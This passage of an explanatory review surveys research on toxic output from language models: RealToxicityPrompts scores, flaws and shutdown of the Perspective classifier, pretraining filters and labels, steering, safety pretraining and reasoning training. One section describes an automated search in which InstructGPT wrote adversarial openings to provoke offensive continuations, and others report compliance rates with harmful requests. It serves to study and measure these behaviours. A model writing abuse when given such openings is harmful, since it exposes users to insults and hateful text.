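| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.35 | 98.8 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.56 | 0.22 | 62.8 | 2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.35 | 99.5 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.19 | 79.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.33 | 87.0 | 5.9 |

The two instruction-tuned models rarely wrote toxic text after harmless prompts, but they did after most of the toxic ones. Zhang and colleagues read a selection of toxic outputs and found that they often contained the same type of toxicity as their prompts, such as profanity or insults.

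Zhang and colleagues describe their toxicity probability as an average score expressed as a percentage, but an average of 98% is impossible when the expected maximum is 0.84. The figures make sense as the share of prompts with a toxic continuation, as in the 2020 test. They still can't be compared directly with the 2020 results. Zhang and colleagues used only some of the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, selected by the developers of the DecodingTrust tests. Jigsaw had also changed Perspective in the meantime, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many continuations each model wrote per prompt. The rise from about 88% to 98% for base models is therefore no evidence that newer ones are worse. Comparisons within the table are safer, such as between each instruction-tuned model and its base model.

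All seven models date from 2022 to 2024. There seem to be no published figures of this kind for the leading models of late 2026. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found that the developers' reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 included tests for safety and bias but not toxicity. They also gave 1,200 toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* to several instruction-tuned open models. The models' expected toxicity averaged 17.7% with neutral instructions and 13.5% when the instructions forbade toxic content. Both figures were higher for versions with further training in reasoning.

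*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four small instruction-tuned models on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups that mostly avoid slurs and swearing. Between 34% and 40% of each model's responses were toxic, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 39.5%.

### Refusing, answering back and changing the subject

A model that doesn't continue the abuse can refuse to write anything, criticise what the prefix says, or change the subject. These responses have very different uses, but all may get a low toxicity score. A continuation that is too short or garbled to be offensive may also get a low score.

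Chat assistants often refuse explicit requests for abuse. In *TriEval* (2026), Claude Haiku and three open chat models refused every such request, and their average toxicity scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.085. The scores differed slightly because some models discussed the request more than others before declining. But an explicit request is easier to recognise than half a sentence from a web page, so these refusals are little evidence of how the models would complete such a fragment.

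Refusal and toxicity can also occur together. One response that Zhang and colleagues quote begins with an insult, then continues "I can't engage with that kind of language." A small experiment reproduced in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) gave 100 toxic openings to GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o refused more often, but its output had the higher average toxicity score, so the models' ranking depends on which measure a tester reports.

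A written refusal is rarely helpful in an auto-completion tool, because it would appear in the middle of the user's draft. The tool can show no suggestion instead, but that would still be a nuisance for a moderator writing a report on abusive posts or a novelist writing a villain's speech.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) tests versions of a model that were asked to moderate conversations by writing critical replies to 128 toxic messages. Without further training, the model never produced a reply that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Versions trained further on Reddit conversations sometimes did, and most of their replies made no attempt at moderation. One explanation the researchers offer is that Reddit training led the model to copy the style of the person it was answering. The results for the original model show that abuse in the context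 need not lead to abuse in the output, since a clear instruction to answer the message gives the model a task other than continuing it.

A better test of completion would sort the continuations into these types before scoring them. Someone would have to read each continuation with its prompt, because "and that is why I left the group" could complete either an insult or a complaint about an insult.

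### What the score measures

Perspective is a model trained on online comments that people had labelled, including comments from Wikipedia and news sites. It rates a text scored 0.9 as more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.6, but not necessarily as nastier.

Gehman and colleagues checked the scores by judging 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 continuations themselves. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the continuations. They treated a score as the probability that a text is toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic.

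In a collection where half the texts are toxic, a toxicity score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, the starting odds are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then gives odds of 9 × 2 ÷ 98, or about 0.18, a probability of about 16%. On these assumptions, most high scores for a model that rarely produces toxic text would be false alarms.

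In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared an ordinary language model with versions altered to be less toxic, for example by removing toxic text from the training data. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per version. On average, people also rated versions with lower Perspective toxicity scores as less toxic. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged most of those from the strongly altered versions to be harmless.

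Many of the false alarms mentioned a minority group. In the version trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Words for minority groups are common in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity.

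Dialect has a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues prompted models with tweets in African-American English and in a variety closer to white speakers' English. The ordinary model's toxicity probability, measured with Perspective, was 72% for the first group and 59% for the second. Human raters gave the continuations nearly equal average scores, 0.11 and 0.10. The human averages are rough because they cover only 100 continuations per group, but they suggest that much of the 13-point difference came from Perspective's scoring.

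Scoring each continuation without its prompt causes errors in both directions. A continuation such as "understand any of this" looks harmless by itself even when it completes an insult begun in the prompt. A rebuttal that repeats the insult to reject it looks more toxic than it is. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective marked replies to hate speech as hateful, and others in which it missed hatred expressed without rude words.

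Welbl and colleagues found that a 20-token continuation can give too little context to judge its toxicity, and that the limit sometimes cuts a harmless word short and leaves a rude one. Agreement between people and Perspective tended to improve with longer continuations.

### Other languages

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 17 languages, with 25,000 prompts in each. Some earlier tests had used prompts translated from English, which can miss forms of abuse found in other languages. Jain and colleagues searched more than 100 million web documents for text originally written in each language, but they found too little toxic text in nine languages and added about 70,000 translated prompts. They made prompts by halving whole documents instead of sentences, so the prompts average about 400 tokens.

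They tested 62 models on 5,000 prompts per language, with ten continuations for each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Their main measure, the average toxicity score of all continuations, ranged from 0.078 for Llama-2-13b-chat, an instruction-tuned model, to 0.328 for Pythia-6.9b, a base model. In the Pythia family, whose models share the same training data, toxicity on English prompts rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off.

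In their results, the correlation between the toxicity of a prompt and that of its continuation was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for instruction-tuned models and 0.49 for models that had also learned from preferences between responses. For highly toxic prompts alone, it was only 0.18 and 0.16 for the two tuned groups. Correlations usually shrink when the prompts are similar in toxicity, but the same groups still reached 0.32 and 0.43 on prompts of low toxicity. The tuned models seem to match the tone of mild prompts but largely stop doing so when the prompt is very toxic.

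Jain and colleagues report more toxicity in languages with less training text. The differences are small for some models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose average toxicity was 0.197 in the languages with the most text and 0.216 in those with the least. All the multilingual models they compared produced highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech.

Errors in Perspective's scores could easily produce differences of this size. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and another in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. An English prompt of 400 tokens is roughly three times that long, so its score may reflect the opening of the document but not the passage just before the continuation.

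*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same collection but counts harmful responses instead of averaging scores. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 4.75% of the English prompts and 5.77% of the German ones, and did worse in languages with less training text.

### New versions and the end of the service

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and did not announce every change. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the 2020 prompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. They call this a 49% decrease, but their counts give 46%. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored in the top quarter of the scale, about 5,000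 would still score there.

They also rescored old continuations from 37 models in HELM, a public comparison of language models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which shifted the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd with the same continuations.

Many studies scored new continuations but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts, so the group of toxic prompts included about 10,000 that the newer version rated harmless. This made models look better than they would have with consistent labels. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all the text whenever they compare models.

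According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests from new users in February. Jigsaw says demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no help with moving to another service and names no successor, mentioning only that Perspective inspired various tools.

None of the alternatives is an obvious replacement. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and shares its definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Anyone can download Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but the tester writes the definition of harmful text into the prompt, so two studies may measure different things under the same name. For other languages, *Omnilingual MT*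 (2026) describes OmniTOX, a classifier that covers 1,600 languages. Given one toxic and one harmless text in the same language, it ranks the toxic one higher about 86% of the time on average.

A new classifier will give different scores even if models behave as before. To help researchers relate new results to old ones, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's before they compare a model from 2027 with GPT-2.

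## Bad text in the pretraining data

A base model continues abuse with more abuse because its pretraining data contained such text. Developers can remove the bad text before training, keep it as it is, or keep it with labels. In the artificial grammar experiments, models trained only on correct sentences handled damaged prefixes poorly, which is one reason to keep some bad text. But a model that has learned to recognise abuse can also imitate it, so the same reasoning may not hold for toxic text.

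### Removing toxic documents

Pretraining raises the probability of words that appear often in the data, so removing toxic documents should make toxic words less likely after any prefix. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this effect and its drawbacks. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing every document that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective. For comparison, they trained one model on all of C4 and another on C4 without its least toxic documents.

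The researchers then scored the models' continuations of prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They also trained each model further to recognise toxic text and tested it on four collections. In one of them, DynaHate, people had written examples to fool classifiers. In the table, higher numbers mean more toxic writing in the third and fourth columns and better recognition in the last:

| Documents removed from C4 | Text left (%) | Toxic writing, toxic prompts | Toxic writing, non-toxic prompts | Recognition, DynaHate (round 4) |
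|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2 | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| None | 100 | 84.6 | 41.8 | 84.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 40.3 | 83.9 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8 | 71.3 | 34.8 | 82.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8 | 65.2 | 30.0 | 81.9 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 19.8 | 75.6 |

Filtering out toxic documents reduced both the models' toxic writing and their ability to recognise toxicity. The model trained without the least toxic documents was the best at recognising toxicity in all four collections, but it also wrote the most toxic text. Removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.5 lowered toxic writing after toxic prompts by 19 points and recognition by only 2. Most of the loss in recognition came with the strictest filter. Even that filter lowered recognition on ToxiGen by less than 1 point, so the loss was mainly in harder cases. The researchers trained each model only once, so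 differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

The strictest filter reduced toxic writing by 53% after non-toxic prompts but by only 35% after toxic ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Perspective scored whole documents, so abusive passages in otherwise mild documents stayed in the data.

The results also depended on the collection. On the Pile, which combines 22 sources including books, code and academic papers, the same threshold removed about as much text but only lowered the score after toxic prompts from 88.9 to 78.5. Filtering with a simple list of forbidden words removed less text and lowered the score more, to 76.1.

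The strictest filter also lowered the models' scores on question-answering tests by 2.7% on average. Having less training text may explain part of the drop, but removing the least toxic 8% raised the scores by 1.7%, so the kind of text seems to matter too. Longpre and colleagues also cite research in which such filters made models worse at predicting text from underrepresented communities, as would be expected if Perspective misclassifies harmless mentions of minority groups as abuse. Because Perspective both chose the documents to remove and graded the output, its errors could also make the filter look more effective than it was.

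When the researchers removed the lowest-quality 9% of C4, judged by similarity to Wikipedia and books, toxic writing after non-toxic prompts rose from 41.8 to 46.0. Books probably account for part of the increase, because they scored high for quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content.

A more precise filter can remove less text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to a model's toxicity, then suppresses the harmful tokens during training and leaves the rest of the document. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in models trained without such measures.

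### Junk text and larger models

Larger models may need less filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. In their main comparison, they trained models for many passes on either a sample of 670 million tokens or one of five filtered versions of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, training on the unfiltered sample eventually gave the best predictions on cleaner text. For the smallest model, the unfiltered sample never seemed likely to become the best choice.

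The researchers then added junk to the training data. In one test, they added documents with the words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. With enough training, a model of 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except at the largest amount, where training had not yet levelled off. They attribute this to a larger model's ability to tell the two kinds of text apart and still learn from the junk which words occur together. One benefit of a mode switch is that the model can learn from bad text without writing like it after good text.

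These results favour keeping low-quality text, but the comparison put the strictest filter at a disadvantage because it left only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, which the models had to repeat many times. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that using no filter would beat a common, looser one only at around 10³⁰ computing operations. They mainly measured how well models predict good text, and also ran some common question-answering tests. A model could do well on all of these and still respond to abusive text by producing more of it.

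### Keeping toxic text to make it easier to suppress

Most users never interact with a base model, because developers first train it further or control it in other ways. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that toxic text in the pretraining data can make these later steps more effective.

Their argument concerns how a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal values. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. For concept i, with a direction vᵢ of length 1, the researchers define entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

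Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i.

If the directions for toxicity and politics had an overlap of 0.8, moving a model's internal values 10 units away from toxicity would also move them 8 units along the direction for politics, which could damage harmless writing. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features became less entangled as their frequency in the training data increased. Training on more toxic text might therefore give a language model a more separate direction for toxicity.

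To test this, the researchers trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The researchers then tried to suppress toxicity, either with an instruction to be respectful or by steering. For steering, they chose the 30 attention heads that best distinguished toxic text and shifted their values away from toxicity while the model wrote. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 and the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better for both:

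| Method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
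| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Pretraining on 4chan text made the model more toxic by default. But with an instruction or steering of the same strength, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the model trained without it. Toxicity under steering was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the pretraining data. At higher shares it rose again, but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan text.

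However, the same strength of steering damaged the 4chan model's general writing more than the other model's, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model (loss 2.85) and strong steering of the other model (loss 2.88) gave almost the same toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts*, 14.3 and 13.3. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was still much less toxic, at 8.2 compared with 19.8. Its advantage therefore depends on the prompts and on how much steering the developer needs.

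Some of the advantage may also be specific to 4chan. Its posts have a distinctive style, so a direction that separates them from ordinary web pages may be easier to find than one that separates an insult from the polite sentence before it. The evidence for a better internal representation is also modest. Simple classifiers trained on the attention heads were only about 1 percentage point more accurate on average in a model with 25% 4chan text, although more of the heads became very accurate. Li and colleagues claim a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data, which is too strong a claim for a study of one small model and one forum. They also don't report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, so it is unclear how well the suppression holds after an abusive prefix.

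### Labelling each passage

A label keeps bad text in the data and gives the user a way to ask for the other kind. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with a formula that also describes the mode switch. If the training data mixes several kinds of text, the probability of the next token x is

P(x | context) = Σₖ P(x | context, k) × P(k | context),

where the sum runs over the kinds of text k. The last factor is the model's estimate of which kind it is continuing. It depends on the context, so whoever writes the context can change it.

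For example, suppose an insult comes next 30% of the time in abusive text and 0.1% of the time in civil text. The probability of an insult is about 1.6% after an opening that has a 5% chance of being abusive, and about 27% after one that has a 90% chance. If the model was trained with labels and is given the label for civil text, it no longer has to estimate whether the text is abusive, and the probability is 0.1% after either opening. This optimistically assumes that a hostile opening does not make civil text ruder.

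In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested labeling the training text of models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile. They scored each sentence with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. When generating text, they gave the model the good marker and blocked it from producing the bad one.

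With no prompt, the average toxicity score fell 92%, from 0.0141 for a model trained in the usual way to 0.0011 for the model trained with labels. Labelling slightly lowered the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks, to 71.4 from 72.1 with ordinary training, while training without the most toxic documents gave 71.0. Labelling worked better when it began at the start of pretraining than when it was used in only the last half or tenth. Google used labels of this kind for its PaLM 2 model, but *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of training text, notes that the company published too little detail for others to repeat the method.

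The labels are only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them. If it marks harmless sentences about gay people as bad, a model trained on those labels will probably avoid the subject when given the good marker. Korbak and colleagues graded the results with the same classifier, Detoxify, so they could not have detected this problem from their scores.

### A good label before a bad prefix

To test the labels against bad openings, the researchers had InstructGPT write some that were likely to lead to offensive text. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT received four openings, chosen mostly from those that had worked best, and wrote 20 more. The model under test then continued each new opening 512 times.

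Each model's worst openings led to continuations with an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the labelled model. The labels still reduced toxicity by 83%, compared with 92% when there was no prompt. The labelled model's average score kept rising from round to round without levelling off, so a longer search would probably have found worse openings.

The labels may have worked as well as they did because they were attached to single sentences. Korbak and colleagues found this much more effective than labelling whole documents. With sentence labels, the training data includes documents in which a bad sentence comes before a good one, so the model can learn how civil text follows abuse. A document labelled good as a whole would contain few such cases.

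Auto-completion makes this harder because people often stop in the middle of a sentence. If someone has typed "People like you are too stupid to", the good marker has to go either before the insult, which it would falsely label as good, or in the middle of the sentence, where no marker appeared in training. In the test above, the software put it before the hostile opening. When the opening is a complete sentence, a simple variation to try would be putting the marker after it.

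Labels in ordinary words may be less effective. In one comparison, Li and colleagues paired each training sentence with a statement of whether it was toxic, and began the test prompts with the statement for non-toxic text. The model's toxicity score on ToxiGen was 19.0, less than half that of the model without labels, but on *RealToxicityPrompts* it was 30.1, compared with 31.2 without labels. If the labelled data was the clean collection, the model would have had few toxic sentences to learn from.

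Castillo and colleagues try to prevent the prefix from changing the label. Their 3-billion-parameter model has a separate component that receives a description of the text to come, chosen from 844 features. The part that writes can use this description but can't change it. During training, they also joined pieces of different documents, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next and the description more useful. They report that this control kept working under hostile prompts that defeated instructions and steering in similar open models. If nobody sets the features, however, the model predicts them from the text so far, so a bad prefix can still influence them.

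### Rewriting bad text and answering it

Developers can also change what the bad text teaches. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. All the models then had the same kind of safety training, followed by training on maths problems, which tends to weaken it. The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests:

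| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 |

The rewrites kept the information but explained why it was sensitive. For example, a page with a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. For the refusals, a model turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives a reason. Other models then learned from essays based on these dialogues. Maini and colleagues say that this moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures its gain of 5.1 points is the smallest of the three steps.

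They also added a warning marker at random places in unsafe text. While the model writes, the software keeps several continuations and checks how likely the warning marker is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and chooses among the rest as usual. This reduced compliance to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only in later training. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), finds that such measures work best when they begin at the start of pretraining or after the first fifth.

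In one test, which was close to auto-completion, the researchers turned harmful requests into unfinished texts and gave them to base models without any later training. The ordinary model completed 44% of them harmfully, and the safety-pretrained model 11%.

Rewriting still depends on a model that can recognize abusive text. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a language model rewrites toxic passages while a smaller model, trained on toxic text, identifies the words to avoid.

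### Recognising abuse without matching it

Maini and colleagues found that training only on safe text made models less safe, while Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text made models write less of it. The two studies measured different behaviours. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and may be worse at this if it has seen little harmful text, but it can avoid writing insults just by giving them a low probability.

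The case for keeping errors in the training data therefore applies only partly to toxic text. In the artificial grammars, even the faulty training sentences consisted mostly of correct symbols, so the models saw many examples of correct text after an error. On the web, an insult is often followed by another insult. Toxic training text may teach a model to recognise abuse, but without labels or added replies it provides fewer examples of a good way to continue.

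Lowering the temperature is also less likely to help than it was in the grammars, because the most likely continuation of an abusive opening may be more abuse. A lower temperature would then make the output more consistently abusive.

Filtering pretraining data may work better for removing knowledge than for preventing toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to retrain to acquire it. Filtering seems to give less lasting protection against toxicity, and the paper speculates that this is because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic.

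Buggy code is hard to identify for removal or labelling. Korbak and colleagues labelled lines of Python by whether they followed the language's style guide, which a program can check automatically, but many bugs appear only when the code runs, and some only with certain inputs. Removing known bugs may not be enough either, because in the study of Java bugs described earlier, models often wrote the bug even when only the fix was in their training data. False statements are even harder to filter. Mohri and colleagues give false text that looks just like good text as an example of data that could do real harm, though they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

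## What training after pretraining changes

After pretraining, developers usually instruction-tune a model, and may then reward it for correct answers or edit its internal numbers directly. Each step can change what the model writes after a prefix that contains errors or toxic text.

### Instruction tuning and oddly split words

Some of the clearest evidence on instruction tuning comes from text without errors. The word " cat", with its leading space, is normally a single token, but it could also be split into a space and "cat", or into four separate characters. The tokenizer always splits a word the same way, so the other versions never appear in training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split correctly spelled text in these unusual ways and gave it to models as a prefix.

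Three instruction-tuned models kept most of their normal scores when their input was split into single-character tokens. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8%, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%. All three still wrote their answers in normal tokens, and they kept more of their scores when they could write out an answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a longer answer helps the model recover by giving it some normal text of its own to continue.

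To find where this ability comes from, researchers compared successive versions of two model families, from the base model to the finished assistant. Each version answered open-ended requests that had been split into single characters. The two main measures were the share of words in the response that are among the 10,000 most common English words, and 1 minus the number of grammar mistakes per word.

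The base models scored at most 0.317 for spelling and 0.260 for grammar. When someone who likes having guests asked for a recipe, one model replied that it was "glade tio hear" about "gauests at your hoome". The reply was on topic, so the model had understood at least part of the request. Supervised fine-tuning alone, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, produced much of the improvement.

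Zheng and colleagues then tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times, changing one thing each time. With normal tuning, its spelling score was 0.786. Training it to predict the requests as well as the responses did no harm, and neither did replacing the usual chat markers with the words "Question" and "Answer". Removing the markers altogether lowered the score to 0.070.

In another version, the researchers discarded the requests and split each response in two. They put the first half where the request had been, kept the chat markers, and trained the model to write the second half. The spelling score was only 0.181. The model apparently needs both a marker and a change of speaker to learn that the text after the marker has its own style.

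This last version is the closest to auto-completion, so its result suggests that a completion tool may lose much of the benefit of instruction tuning if it treats a draft and its continuation as one document. Putting the draft in a user's message and asking the assistant for the next sentence might preserve more of that benefit. These are inferences from a small model and an unusual kind of damage, but they would be easy to test with typos.

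### Reading the prefix and imitating it

Zheng and colleagues think that base and tuned models can both read the odd tokens but mistake them for misspellings, which the base model then imitates. They ran two small tests of this on Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, the base model correctly repeated an oddly split word 90.8% of the time and the tuned model 92.0%. In the second, the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was only split oddly. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

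The first result is firmer evidence, since the second would also fit a model that is bad at spotting misspellings of any kind. The first shows that the base model didn't write garbled text because it couldn't recognise the words, since the tuned model recognised them hardly any better but wrote normally afterwards.

This helps explain an apparent conflict with the MulTypo tests, in which instruction-tuned models often lost at least as many points to typos as base models did. Those tests counted right answers, whereas the comparison of training stages mainly measured fluent writing, and a tuned model can misread a question and still answer it in fluent English. For example, the tuned OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was given as single characters. Tuned models also tend to start from higher scores, so they have more points to lose.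 Instruction tuning seems to make the style of the response depend less on the style of the prefix, but it doesn't seem to improve comprehension much.

### Training on planted mistakes

Instruction tuning does not stop models from copying wrong answers, since the assistants in the earlier conversation tests did so. Nam and colleagues tried to eliminate this copying with a variant of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each of the model's answers and training makes right answers more likely. They planted wrong answers in the conversation before each question but still rewarded the model only for the right answer.

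They trained three small instruction-tuned models in this way, and trained copies of the same models without planted mistakes for comparison. One set of training questions was about school science. The researchers tested the resulting models on further science questions and on two harder exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The other set was about what people in short stories think and want, and they tested those models on similar questions and two further collections on social reasoning. The table gives average scores when the test conversation contained wrong answers:

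| Model and planted mistakes | Science and exams, ordinary training | Science and exams, training with mistakes | Social reasoning, ordinary training | Social reasoning, training with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, three of its own | 39.5 | 42.8 | 46.3 | 62.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, three of its own | 28.8 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, three of its own | 58.6 | 58.4 | 47.3 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, one from the user | 12.7 | 45.4 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
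| Gemma-2-2B, one from the user | 29.9 | 44.8 | 22.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, one from the user | 62.7 | 61.8 | 40.4 | 61.0 |

Nam and colleagues summarise these results as a gain over ordinary training of 43% when the mistakes seemed to be the model's own and 60% when they came from the user. The averages in the table match the 60% figure but give about 38% instead of 43%. The same change to another method, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, gave gains of 34% and 35%.

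The averages combine very different results. Every model improved on social reasoning, but Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three, gained nothing on science and exams. Qwen2.5-3B's gain on science and exams after a user's mistake is large partly because it is measured against ordinary training, which had lowered the model's score from 31.8 to 12.7.

The MMLU-Pro results offer little support for the researchers' claim that the gains carry over to new subjects. With three planted mistakes, training on mistakes raised the score by about 1 point for Qwen2.5-3B and about 6 for Gemma, but lowered it by about 2 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen2.5-3B reached only 16.9%, compared with 45.1% before training when no mistakes were planted. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B scored 17.7% after the training, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably still copying.

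The self-correction results were also disappointing. The models answered each question up to three times, with their earlier answers in the conversation but no feedback. After three attempts at GPQA, the models trained on mistakes beat those with ordinary training by 1 point (about two of the 198 questions) for both Qwen models and by 8 points for Gemma. On a collection of social questions, the differences ranged from 0 to 2 points.

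Nam and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that when a mistake is planted, the model can often solve the problem and only has to avoid repeating the wrong answer. If the model made the mistake itself, it may be unable to solve the problem, and ignoring its first attempt will not help. The explanation is plausible, and it implies that this kind of training has limited benefit for an agent whose context is full of genuine mistakes.

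### Reasoning training and toxic prompts

Reasoning training seemed to protect models from their own wrong answers in the running-total task, but it made them more toxic on average in Kini and colleagues' tests. The size of the effect depended on how a model had learned to reason.

The researchers compared instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reasoning models of the same sizes, made in three ways. Some had learned to reproduce written examples of reasoning. Others had learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good reasoning. A third group had learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model, which researchers call distillation. Each model had to continue the toxic openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* under instructions that were neutral, forbade toxic content or demanded it. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100, worked out from the individual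 models' results so that each group appears beside its own instruction-tuned counterparts:

| How the model learned to reason | Neutral, before | Neutral, after | Forbidden, before | Forbidden, after | Demanded, before | Demanded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples | 24.0 | 41.9 | 18.7 | 40.9 | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.7 | 31.4 | 6.8 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 44.9 |
| Distillation | 20.0 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 37.7 | 45.1 |

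Kini and colleagues compare the three groups with the average of all five instruction-tuned models, and conclude that written examples did the most harm and reinforcement learning only moderate harm. When each model is compared with its own counterpart, reinforcement learning produced the larger rise under neutral instructions, about 22 points compared with 18 for written examples. When the instructions forbade toxicity, written examples did the most harm.

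Models trained on written examples of reasoning also responded less to instructions. Models without this training scored 18.7 when the instructions forbade toxicity and 47.5 when they demanded it, a range of nearly 29 points. With the training, the range was 8 points. This may matter more to a developer than the higher average, because instructions are the easiest way to control a model and here they had little effect.

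Distillation did little harm on average, but results varied widely between models. The distilled Qwen2.5-7B was less toxic than its counterpart under all three kinds of instruction, scoring 15.7 compared with 32.6 under neutral ones. The distilled Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.1 when instructed to be toxic, compared with 8.1 for its counterpart. With only three or four models in each group, the ranking of the methods could easily change. The models also differ in more than how they learned to reason, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

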